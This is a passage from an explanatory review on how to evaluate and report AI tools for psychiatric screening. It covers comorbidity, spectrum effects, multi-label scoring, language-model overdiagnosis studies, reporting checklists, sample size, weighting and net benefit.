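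The largest study is *Exploring Comorbidity Within Mental Disorders Among a Danish National Population* (Plana-Ripoll, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019). It used psychiatric hospital records for 5.9 million people and sorted their diagnoses into ten broad categories, such as mood disorders and eating disorders. A diagnosis in any category raised the rate of later diagnoses in all nine others, by a factor of 2 to 49.

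About 10% of people with a first diagnosis of a mood disorder were also diagnosed with a neurotic disorder (an anxiety or stress-related condition) within a month, and 23% to 24% were within five years. Among those whose mood disorder was diagnosed before age 20, the five-year figure was 31% for men and 38% for women.

Hospital records leave out people treated only by a family doctor and people who never seek help. In *Comorbidity within mental disorders*, McGrath, Lim and colleagues (2020) covered both groups by using interviews with 145,990 adults in 27 countries. They again found that each of the 24 specific disorders they studied raised the risk of every other, typically by a factor of 12.

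Plana-Ripoll and colleagues cite community surveys in which 45% to 54% of people with one disorder had at least one more during their lives. In *Comorbidity and temporal associations between mental disorders among college students*, 27.0% of students had had one disorder and 38.6% had had two or more, so 59% of those with any disorder had had more than one. Only about a fifth of the invited students responded, so those figures may be too high.

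Patients in treatment have even more diagnoses. In *Predictors and barriers to minimally adequate treatment among treated individuals*, 1,838 people had 3,538 treated diagnoses, an average of nearly two each, although the survey counted only nine disorders.

Some of the comorbidity seen in clinics comes from who ends up in treatment. Suppose two unrelated disorders each affect 10% of people, and a fifth of those with each disorder go to a clinic because of it. Of everyone with at least one of the disorders, 5% have both. Among the clinic's patients, the share is 9%, because someone with both disorders has two reasons to go.

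### Real comorbidity and shared symptoms

A person with two diagnoses may have only one disorder. Poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating are on the DSM-5 symptom lists for both major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. The anxiety diagnosis requires only three of the six symptoms on its list, so depression alone can account for all three. It also requires excessive worry on most days for six months, but a tool that mainly counts symptoms can easily miss that requirement.

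Both diagnostic manuals have rules to prevent double counting. For example, someone who has had a manic episode gets a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, without a second diagnosis of major depression for their low periods. *Psychiatric comorbidity*, a theoretical paper, objects that the Danish study did not apply these rules and concludes that the study's finding of widespread comorbidity rests on an inadequate use of the manual. McGrath and colleagues did not apply the rules either.

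The timing of the diagnoses suggests that the critics are partly right. In Denmark, the rate of neurotic disorders was 78 times the usual rate in the first six months after a mood disorder diagnosis. Plana-Ripoll and colleagues say that such early peaks may reflect doctors' uncertainty. If a psychiatrist changes a diagnosis after a few weeks, the register contains both, though the patient may have only one disorder.

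But the rate was still about four times the usual one after 15 years, which is hard to explain by revised diagnoses. Shared causes, including genetic ones, more likely explain the lasting increase.

Some of the strongest links McGrath and colleagues found were between closely related disorders. For instance, people with bulimia later developed binge-eating disorder at 62 times the usual rate. Either overlapping criteria or shared causes would produce that pattern.

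The same AI output can be right or wrong depending on whether the reference standard applies exclusion rules. If a tool flags generalised anxiety in a depressed patient, an interview that ignores these rules may confirm the diagnosis, while a clinician who applies them may attribute all the symptoms to depression.

### Specificity is an average over different non-cases

The non-cases in a test for bipolar disorder include healthy people and people with depression, and a tool may clear one group much more reliably than the other. Its overall specificity is a weighted average:

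specificity = sum over all kinds of non-case (share of non-cases × specificity for that kind)

Suppose a bipolar screen has 80% sensitivity. Its specificity is 95% among people without depression but 75% among people with it, because the tool sometimes takes agitation or irritability for mania. A primary care service screens 10,000 people:

| Group | People | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
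| Bipolar disorder | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Depression only | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |
| Neither | 8,900 | 5% | 445 |

The tool wrongly flags 695 of the 9,900 people without bipolar disorder, so its overall specificity is 93%. People with depression make up a tenth of the non-cases but more than a third of the false alarms.

A mood clinic now adopts the tool because of that 93% specificity. Of every 1,000 patients there, 200 have bipolar disorder and 800 have depression only. The tool finds 160 of the 200 cases. At 93% specificity, the clinic would expect 56 false alarms and a PPV of 74%. But all the clinic's non-cases are depressed, so the tool raises 200 false alarms and the PPV is 44%. This is a spectrum effect, caused here entirely by the mix of non-cases.

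The gap looks smaller, though still substantial, in the studies of bipolar classifiers that Pan and colleagues pooled. The positive likelihood ratio was 7.7 against healthy people and 4.7 against people with depression. In a clinic where 20% of patients had bipolar disorder, a ratio of 7.7 would give a PPV of 66%, and a ratio of 4.7 would give 54%. The ratio against healthy people is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 21.9.

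*AI at the Bedside of Psychiatry* (Daescu, Daescu and colleagues, 2026) excluded comparisons with healthy people and pooled six studies that compared bipolar disorder with depression in patients' first episode of illness. The average AUROC was 0.84, but individual studies ranged from 0.68 to 0.91, and none reported calibration.

In first episodes, what counts as an error also depends on when the diagnosis is made. Bipolar disorder often begins with depression, and a person who has not had a manic or hypomanic episode does not yet meet its criteria. If a tool flags this person for bipolar disorder and mania follows two years later, a study that fixed the reference diagnosis at the first visit will have counted a correct prediction as a false positive.

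Sensitivity is also an average over cases with and without other disorders. Suppose a tool detects 80% of people who have only obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), but 50% of those who are also depressed, because they talk mostly about their low mood. If 20% of people with OCD in the community are depressed, the tool's sensitivity there is 74%. In a clinic where 60% of people with OCD are depressed, it is 62%.

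#### Bipolar questionnaires and borderline personality disorder

Psychiatrists had this problem with paper questionnaires long before they had language models. The Mood Disorder Questionnaire, a common screen for bipolar disorder, asks about past periods of irritability, racing thoughts, risky behaviour or overspending. People with borderline personality disorder have unstable moods and often act on impulse, so they can truthfully answer yes to many of these questions.

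*Screening for Bipolar Disorder and Finding Borderline Personality Disorder* (Zimmerman, Galione and colleagues, 2010) reports that psychiatric outpatients who screened positive on a bipolar disorder questionnaire were about as likely to have borderline personality disorder as bipolar disorder.

The two conditions differ mostly in how long moods last. A manic episode lasts at least a week and a milder hypomanic one at least four days, whereas moods in borderline personality disorder usually shift within hours. A tool that detects irritability and impulsiveness in a transcript, but not how long they lasted, will probably repeat the questionnaire's mistake.

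Zimmerman and colleagues could identify the source of the false alarms because they also interviewed patients about personality disorders. A study that checked only for bipolar disorder would have recorded the same false alarms without showing that many of the people flagged had another serious condition. Some patients have both bipolar disorder and a personality disorder, and for them the positive screen is correct.

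### When the answer key has one diagnosis per patient

When an answer key lists only each patient's main diagnosis, a correct second diagnosis looks like an error. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* used this kind of key for its Chinese inpatients.

*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, by Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, used 106 cases from the teaching book *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*. The book's contributors had given 62 patients one diagnosis, 43 patients two to five, and one patient none, for a total of 163 diagnoses. If the answer key had kept only one diagnosis for each of the 105 diagnosed patients, and a tool had named all 163 correctly, 58 of its correct diagnoses would have been counted as false positives, giving it a PPV of 64%.

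An answer key that lists only the main diagnosis can distort measured accuracy more for rare disorders than for common ones, because the main diagnosis is often the common one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inpatients have an eating disorder, and 12 of those 20 also have depression as their main diagnosis. The key then lists only eight eating disorders. A tool that flags all 20 patients gets a PPV of 40%, while a tool that flags only the eight gets a perfect score. The key also understates the prevalence of eating disorders, at 0.8% instead of 2%.

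A tool that can give only one answer also has to leave out one of the two disorders, and the training and prevalence effects described earlier make it more likely to keep depression.

Some researchers avoid the problem by excluding patients with more than one disorder, as in MentalDx Bench. That makes the scoring fair, but it can remove about half of a clinic's patients. The excluded patients also tend to be more severely ill and have a worse outlook, according to *Combinations of mental disorders and their association with mortality*.

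### Three ways to score the same answer

Even with a complete answer key, the score depends on how researchers treat answers that are partly right. Suppose a patient has depression and OCD but not generalised anxiety disorder (GAD). The table shows how five possible answers would score.

| Tool's answer | Exact match | At least one correct | By condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, OCD | Right | Right | Both found |
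| Depression | Wrong | Right | Depression found, OCD missed |
| Depression, GAD | Wrong | Right | Depression found, OCD missed, false alarm for GAD |
| Depression, OCD, GAD | Wrong | Right | Both found, false alarm for GAD |
| GAD | Wrong | Wrong | Both missed, false alarm for GAD |

Exact matching gives the last four answers the same score, although one finds both disorders and another finds neither. It also becomes stricter as the list of conditions grows, because each added condition is another chance for error.

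Requiring at least one correct diagnosis has the opposite fault, because extra answers can never lower the score. A tool that listed every disorder in the manual would get 100%. The method also hides missed rare disorders. If half of a clinic's patients with eating disorders were also depressed, a tool that always answered "depression" would be scored as correct for half of them without detecting any eating disorders.

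The scoring methods can give very different results on the teaching cases. A tool that gave exactly one correct diagnosis for each of the 105 patients with a disorder would score 100% for at least one correct diagnosis and 59% for exact matches, and would find 64% of the 163 diagnoses.

Scoring by condition takes up more space, but it is the only one of the three methods that shows which disorder the tool missed.

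Tests that allow more than one correct label per case are fairly new in this field. *Still Not Quite There!* (Hengle et al., 2024) introduced an early one for language models, the ANGST dataset, in which psychologists labelled social media posts as showing depression, anxiety, both or neither. GPT-4 generally did best, but no model had an F1 above 72% at sorting posts into these groups. Those models are now several generations old, and a post gives much less information than an interview.

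The newer *MENTALBENCH*, described earlier, also includes cases with more than one correct diagnosis. Its results would not have shown over- and under-diagnosis if naming one correct diagnosis had been enough for an answer to count as correct.

### How often language models add wrong diagnoses

Pendse and colleagues tested six language models on 97 DSM-5 training cases. The most accurate, GPT-4o, gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, but it also added diagnoses that were not in the answer key in 70.3% of cases. If only exact matches with the key counted as correct, GPT-4o would score at most 29.7%.

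Pendse and colleagues designed this audit mainly to look for bias. They changed the patients' names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups while keeping the symptoms the same. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the differences in some diagnoses. For example, GPT-4o diagnosed antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour.

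#### Adding expert rules

In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of wrong diagnoses. They first asked three GPT models directly for the diagnoses in cases from the same book, then had the models work through decision trees adapted from a professional handbook. At each step the model answered a yes-or-no question about the case, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and the answers led towards or away from a diagnosis.

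| GPT-4o | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 76.7% | 40.4% |
| With decision trees | 70.9% | 65.3% |

In a set of cases with 100 true diagnoses, these percentages would mean about 77 correct and 113 wrong diagnoses when the researchers asked directly, and about 71 correct and 38 wrong with the trees. Using the trees would miss six more correct diagnoses but prevent about 75 wrong ones. That seems worthwhile unless the six are disorders that nobody else would notice.

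Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that the models at first confused substance use with medical side effects and misread some clinical terms, so the researchers had to rewrite the questions. Sarma told Dolan that the models would probably do much worse with real patients.

#### Reasoning models and self-checking

The follow-up study used the 106 cases described above to compare two models that answer straight away (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off) with two that first generate a chain of reasoning (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro). Newer systems have overtaken all four.

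As a self-check, the researchers also took the model's diagnoses two at a time and asked it whether the patient needed both or whether one was "better explained by the other". If the model chose only one, they dropped the other. The table gives the counts before and after this check and the F1 scores calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 → 121 | 133 → 79 | 39 → 42 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
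| GPT-4.1 | 125 → 120 | 108 → 72 | 38 → 43 | 0.63 → 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 127 → 121 | 86 → 67 | 36 → 42 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| o3-pro | 135 → 126 | 48 → 40 | 28 → 37 | 0.78 → 0.77 |

Before self-checking, the reasoning models gave far fewer wrong diagnoses than the other models and found slightly more of the right ones. Sarma and colleagues found that both reasoning and self-checking significantly improved PPV, but neither had a significant effect on sensitivity. Reasoning may not explain all of the difference between the models, since the two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, probably differ from the other two in other ways.

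The self-check helped the weaker models most. It removed 54 wrong diagnoses and only three correct ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's output, but eight wrong and nine correct ones from o3-pro's. Sarma and colleagues call o3-pro with the check the best performer overall. Its F1 was slightly higher without the check, but the difference is too small to show which version is better.

The check works like the manuals' rules against double counting, so it can also delete a real second disorder. It can only remove disorders from the list, so it can't recover one that the model left out at the start.

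One of the 106 patients had no disorder, and every model gave that patient at least one diagnosis. This is weak evidence of overdiagnosis, because the prompt had told the models that each patient had "one or more" diagnoses, and a single case cannot show how often the models diagnose healthy people. PPV would probably be much lower in ordinary screening.

#### Symptoms or diagnoses?

Language models do not seem to exaggerate at every stage of an assessment. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* asked ten models and 108 early-career clinicians to rate 100 individual symptoms and signs in three simulated interviews. The clinicians, rather than the models, tended to infer symptoms that were not there. The models more often rated items "not assessable", even items that could be rated from a transcript. GPT-5.1, one of the two most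 accurate models, did better than the average clinician on all three interviews.

Three interviews are a very small sample, and the clinicians watched video while the models read transcripts. The models were also newer than those in the overdiagnosis studies, so they may have been better. But if the result holds up, the extra diagnoses may come more from diagnosing several disorders from the same symptoms than from detecting symptoms that aren't there. That would also help explain why decision trees, which make a model rule out one disorder before diagnosing another, reduced the errors so much.

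## How should evaluators report performance across conditions?

Evaluators should give each condition its own row of results, showing how many cases they tested, what errors the tool made, and what share of its positive results would be right where clinics plan to use it. Current guidelines for medical AI list many of these figures as items to report, but are worded as if a tool looks for only one condition.

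### What the guidelines ask for

Four documents are relevant to AI screening:

- STARD-AI is a checklist for papers that measure how accurately an AI test detects a condition. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 18 items that are new or different from the previous version, STARD 2015.
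- TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers on models that predict a diagnosis or a future event, published by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*.
- TRIPOD-LLM adapts that checklist to language models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, say they will keep revising it, so the details below apply to the version of January 2025.
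- PROBAST+AI is a set of questions for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased, from Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*.

The table compares the wording of the four checklists. Their longer explanatory documents may ask for more.

| Does it ask about... | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the data represent the intended population | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
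| Whether the sample was large enough | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Results for subgroups of patients | If analysed | Yes | No | No |
| Calibration | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Methods for handling class imbalance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between the people who set the reference diagnoses | No | No | Yes | No |

STARD-AI is the most explicit about prevalence. It includes an item on whether the data match the distribution of the condition that researchers would expect in the tool's intended population. It also covers how severe the cases were and which other diagnoses the non-cases had, both already in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. With those two facts, a reader can tell whether a test for bipolar disorder had to distinguish people with the condition from people with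 depression or only from healthy people.

A reporting checklist does not guarantee complete reporting. One research team filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a test that analyses sound recordings, but left the items on sample size and fairness blank.

TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting the number of people with and without the outcome. If researchers rebalanced their data, they should say why and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. PROBAST+AI adds a check that the test data were not rebalanced in the same way. A developer who used SMOTE on the training data should therefore test the model on real patients in their original proportions.

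The subgroups in TRIPOD+AI are mainly social and demographic, such as sex or ethnicity. Comparisons between them should use sensitivity and specificity rather than accuracy, since prevalence may differ between groups.

All four documents refer to "the outcome" or "the target condition" in the singular. A paper on a tool that screens for 12 disorders could arguably satisfy them with one set of results for "any disorder". None of the checklists includes an item for the PPV at the prevalence in the clinics that will use the tool, the conditions included in an average, or which conditions the tool confuses with each other.

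In PROBAST+AI, Moons and colleagues tell assessors to answer the questions separately for each model when a study covers several. Assessors could extend this approach to a tool that screens for 12 disorders by treating it as 12 models, each with its own cases, non-cases and reference standard.

### A table with one row per condition

The next table shows what such a report could look like, using invented numbers. The imaginary study tests a tool on adults registered with family doctors and uses the SCID interview as its reference standard.

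| Condition | Cases and sampling | Agreement in 200 repeat interviews | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Accuracy (majority-class baseline) | PPV at stated prevalence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 100 cases in a random sample of 1,000 | Both yes 17, one yes 6, both no 177 | 85% (77–91) | 90% (88–92) | 89.5% (90%) | 31% at 5%, 49% at 10%, 68% at 20% | Average predicted risk 12%, observed 10% |
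| Schizophrenia | 82 cases in an enriched sample of 1,900, weighted | Both yes 7, one yes 3, both no 190 | 82% (58–94) | 93% (91–94) | 93% (99%) | 5% at 0.5%, 10% at 1%, 19% at 2% | Average predicted risk 3%, observed 1% |

The tool's sensitivity is similar for the two conditions and its specificity is slightly higher for schizophrenia, so the lower PPV for schizophrenia comes from its lower prevalence.

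The prevalences in the PPV column should come from settings whose patients resemble those in the test. Adding a PPV for a psychiatric ward to this table would be misleading, because spectrum effects would probably change the sensitivity and specificity there.

The calibration column shows only whether the tool's probabilities are right on average. For schizophrenia they are three times too high, so a clinic that wanted to interview everyone with a risk of 5% or more would interview too many people. A plot of predicted against observed risk would show whether the error is worse for some patients than others. If a language model outputs only yes or no, there are no probabilities to check, and the evaluator should say so.

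#### Reporting the reliability of the diagnosis

The agreement column gives counts because the usual summary statistics also depend on how common each answer is. In Safe-Psych, the test on notes from a Romanian hospital, two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and they agreed on 90.4% of notes. Presacan and colleagues report a moderate Cohen's kappa of 0.593 and a high Gwet's AC1 of 0.874 for these judgments.

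Kappa and AC1 both measure how far agreement exceeds chance, but they estimate chance differently. Because most notes contained enough information, the psychiatrists' expected agreement by chance is about 76% under kappa and about 24% under AC1. Readers can calculate either statistic from the counts.

Evaluators should also report what information the reference diagnosis was based on. Presacan and colleagues used diagnoses made from the anonymised notes instead of the hospital's own, partly because the hospital's clinicians had met the patients and might have known things missing from the notes. This makes the comparison fair to the models, but it cannot show whether the models would agree with someone who had interviewed the patient.

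### How many cases are enough?

GPT-4.0 found all eight cases of developmental disorder in the Chinese hospital records, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval about 63% to 100%). The lower limit is about 63% because a model with that true sensitivity would still find all eight cases about 2.5% of the time (0.63⁸), the conventional cutoff for the lower end of a 95% interval.

Researchers can work out in advance how many cases they need. For an expected sensitivity s and a margin of error d, the approximate number is:

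cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025, or about 196 cases. Dividing that by the prevalence gives the number of people to test.

| Margin of error | Cases | People at 15.5% prevalence | People at 1% | People at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | about 320 | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| 5 points | 196 | about 1,260 | 19,600 | 196,000 |

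The 15.5% and 0.1% columns correspond to the US estimates for major depression and anorexia nervosa.

The formula is unreliable for small samples and for sensitivities close to 100%. If a tool detected all eight of eight cases, for example, the formula would give a margin of error of zero. Evaluators should use an exact method in these situations.

Comparing sensitivity between two conditions takes more cases than measuring it for either one with the same precision. If each sensitivity has a margin of error of five percentage points, the difference between them has a margin of about seven. Dividing the cases by sex or age widens these margins further.

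A result from a few cases is still worth publishing. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error, from imprecision, which comes from a small sample. Eight properly chosen cases give an imprecise figure, but other researchers can later combine it with results from other studies if the paper includes the counts.

### Enriched samples and weights

Researchers can avoid interviewing 19,600 people by enriching the sample with likely cases and weighting the results, as the US prevalence survey did. The schizophrenia row in the invented table comes from a study of this kind. The researchers ask 10,000 adults to fill in a short questionnaire about psychotic symptoms, then interview all 1,000 high scorers but only a random tenth of the 9,000 low scorers.

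| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| People who filled in the questionnaire | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| People interviewed | 1,000 | 900 |
| Weight per person interviewed | 1 | 10 |
| Cases found in the interviews | 80 | 2 |
| Cases flagged by the AI tool | 72 | 1 |
| Non-cases flagged by the AI tool | 276 | 45 |

Each person's weight is one divided by their chance of being interviewed. A low scorer had a one-in-ten chance, so each one interviewed represents ten people. The two cases found among the low scorers therefore represent 20, which brings the estimated total to 100 cases among the 10,000 adults.

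| | Ignoring the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73 ÷ 82 = 89% | (72 + 10) ÷ (80 + 20) = 82% |
| Specificity | 82% | 93% |
| PPV | 73 ÷ 394 = 19% | 82 ÷ 808 = 10% |

Without the weights, the PPV is almost twice as high as it would be in the population, because the interviewed group has more than four times the usual share of cases. Sensitivity is also too high, because the tool detects high scorers more easily and the sample contains too many of them.

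Enrichment cut the number of interviews from 10,000 to 1,900 but made the weighted sensitivity less precise. Its interval is roughly 58% to 94%, compared with 80% to 94% for a simple sample in which the tool found 73 of 82 cases. Two low scorers account for a fifth of the weight. If the tool had flagged both, the estimate would have been 92%, and if it had flagged neither, 72%. Interviewing more low scorers would improve precision more than finding extra high scorers.

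Weights work only if everyone in the target population had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the researchers had instead recruited 82 patients from a schizophrenia clinic, people who had never sought treatment would have had no chance of selection, and no weight could make the clinic's patients represent them.

#### Pooling cases from several sites

Researchers can also combine cases from many clinics. Ten clinics with 20 cases each would provide 200, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points if every clinic's patients were equally easy to detect. In practice, patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each extra patient from that clinic adds less information.

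The standard adjustment divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per site and r is the correlation between results from the same site. With 20 cases per site and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so the 200 cases are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. If the 200 cases came from forty clinics with five cases each, they would be equivalent to about 167.

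All the sites should use the same reference interview, since the type of interview can change measured sensitivity, as it did for the PHQ-9. Collins and colleagues also ask researchers who examine variation between hospitals to report it. This matters because a tool can perform well on average and still fail at a particular clinic.

### Net benefit and decision thresholds

Sensitivity and PPV do not say whether using a tool does more good than harm. For that, a clinic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one case. It can do so by choosing a threshold t, the lowest probability of the condition at which following up would be worthwhile. Net benefit then combines the two kinds of result for a group of N people:

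net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

If the follow-up for possible schizophrenia is a short telephone call, a clinic might call anyone with at least a 5% chance of having the disorder. It would then accept 19 unnecessary calls to reach one case, so each false alarm counts as a loss of 1/19 of a case. If the follow-up is a long assessment that takes an appointment from another patient, the threshold might be 20%, and each false alarm would count as a loss of a quarter of a case.

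At 1% prevalence, the invented tool finds about 8.2 cases of schizophrenia and raises 72.6 false alarms per 1,000 people.

| Net benefit per 1,000 people | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool | 8.2 − 72.6 ÷ 19 = 4.4 | 8.2 − 72.6 ÷ 4 = −10 |
| Following up everyone | −42 | −238 |
| Following up nobody | 0 | 0 |

If the clinic follows up positive screens with telephone calls, using the tool is as good as finding 4.4 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. If it follows up with long assessments, it would do better without the tool. Net benefit is above zero whenever the PPV is higher than the threshold, and the tool's PPV of 10% is above the threshold for telephone calls but below the one for long assessments.

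For depression at 10% prevalence, the same tool finds 85 cases and raises 90 false alarms per 1,000 people. Its net benefit is 62.5 even at the 20% threshold. A clinic could therefore reasonably turn on the depression check and leave the schizophrenia check off, or use both with different follow-up for each.

Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about harm, so evaluators should report net benefit over a range of thresholds and let the clinic choose. The range should differ between conditions. An untreated first episode of psychosis may do more damage than untreated mild depression, which would justify a lower threshold for psychosis. But a false alarm for schizophrenia may frighten people more than one for depression. TRIPOD+AI gives clinical utility as an example of what to measure, and PROBAST+AI names net benefit.

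### Should there be a single headline score?

Developers and journalists want a single number to summarize performance, and leaderboards can hardly rank tools without one. The choice of number can determine which tool ranks first. The table below compares two hypothetical tools on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have depression and ten have schizophrenia. Both tools raise the same number of false alarms for each condition.

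| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Depression cases found | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Schizophrenia cases found | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Weighted average sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| Macro average sensitivity | 65% | 80% |
| Harm-weighted sensitivity, with schizophrenia counting five times as much per case | 73% | 80% |

Evaluators can justify using the weighted average because it gives each patient equal weight. Tool A finds 94 people who need help and Tool B finds 88, and a health service may see no reason to value one patient's diagnosis above another's.

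Supporters of the macro average reply that a tool can then neglect every rare disorder with almost no effect on its score. But the macro average also gives patients different weights. If a test set has ten times as many cases of depression as of schizophrenia, each missed case of schizophrenia counts ten times as much as a missed case of depression. That ratio changes with the mix of patients in the test set, so it makes little sense as a measure of relative harm.

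A harm-weighted score makes the value judgement explicit. In this example, Tool B is better if missing a case of schizophrenia is more than 2.5 times as bad as missing a case of depression, and Tool A is better otherwise. But there is no agreed list of such ratios for psychiatric disorders, and a developer could choose ones that favour its own product.

The remaining option is to publish no overall score. Van Calster and colleagues recommend several measures and plots even for a single condition. If a tool is excellent for eating disorders and poor for bipolar disorder, an overall score would not help a clinic, which will want to know how the tool performs on the conditions it treats.

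A clinical study should probably not publish a headline score, since its readers can use the table. A leaderboard that must rank models could use macro average sensitivity at a fixed specificity, along with the lowest sensitivity for any one condition. It should also publish the harm ratio at which the ranking of the top models would change. Conditions with fewer than about 50 cases belong in the table, but not in the average or the minimum, where chance would have too much influence.

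### Rules for benchmarks

Benchmark developers should publish the list of conditions included in each average before anyone runs a model, and the scoring software should average only those conditions. This would prevent the kind of averaging error that probably lowered the macro scores in the Chinese study. Readers could detect that error only because the paper reported a separate score for each category.

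Evaluators should also publish the full confusion matrix, a table with a row for each reference diagnosis and a column for each answer, plus columns for "no disorder", refusals and answers not on the list. Readers can use it to calculate most of the scores discussed so far. They can also adjust for a different mix of patients, for example by calculating specificity for bipolar disorder among depressed people only.

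A matrix of this kind records only one diagnosis and one answer per patient. Many psychiatric patients have more than one disorder, so benchmarks should allow several of each and publish a separate two-by-two table for every condition. A file listing the reference diagnoses and the model's answers for each case would be even more useful, because it would show which extra diagnoses a model adds for which patients. Such files can put patients' privacy at risk. Presacan and colleagues addressed this by generalising details such as age and requiring users to apply for access and agree not to identify anyone.

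TRIPOD-LLM recommends reporting the model's version, the prompt and the settings. The reported prompt should include any list of diagnoses the model could choose from, since suggesting a rare disorder without a list may be harder than picking it from one. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so other benchmarks could repeat their runs, as Presacan and colleagues did. They ran four of their models five times each and found consistent trends.

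When models answer in free text, researchers often use another language model to mark the answers, which can also make mistakes. In Safe-Psych, GPT-5.4 sorted responses into diagnosing, asking for more information and declining to answer. On 149 responses that people had also sorted, it reached a macro F1 of 0.84, lower than the agreement between people. Presacan and colleagues warn that small differences between models may come from marking errors. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, so an independent marker would have been preferable. Evaluators who test many conditions should check the marker separately for each, because it may accept loose wording more readily for one disorder than for another.

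### How well do published studies do?

Existing surveys suggest that most psychiatric AI studies fall well short of these standards, although the surveys cover older kinds of tools. Morgado cites a review of diagnostic models that use brain scans. The review rated 83.1% of the models at high risk of bias, judged 71.7% to have inadequate samples, and considered none applicable to clinical practice. Phone-sensing studies are usually small and rarely test the model on outside data.

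Morgado also reports that studies rarely plan or publish results for subgroups. Chen and colleagues criticize studies of biological markers because they often lack a proper group of non-cases. Without one, researchers cannot measure specificity.

Some reviewers have begun to use the newer tools. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* applied PROBAST+AI to models meant to detect suicide risk from people's posts. It rated at least five studies at high risk of bias overall, in each case partly because of the participants or data sources. The reviewers used ChatGPT for preliminary judgements and made the final ones themselves.

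There does not yet seem to be a survey of how often studies of language models report psychiatric screening results separately for each condition. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely papers follow that checklist, which would help with part of such a survey. The survey would also need items on PPV at a stated prevalence, the conditions included in each average, and the confusion matrix, because TRIPOD+AI does not include them.
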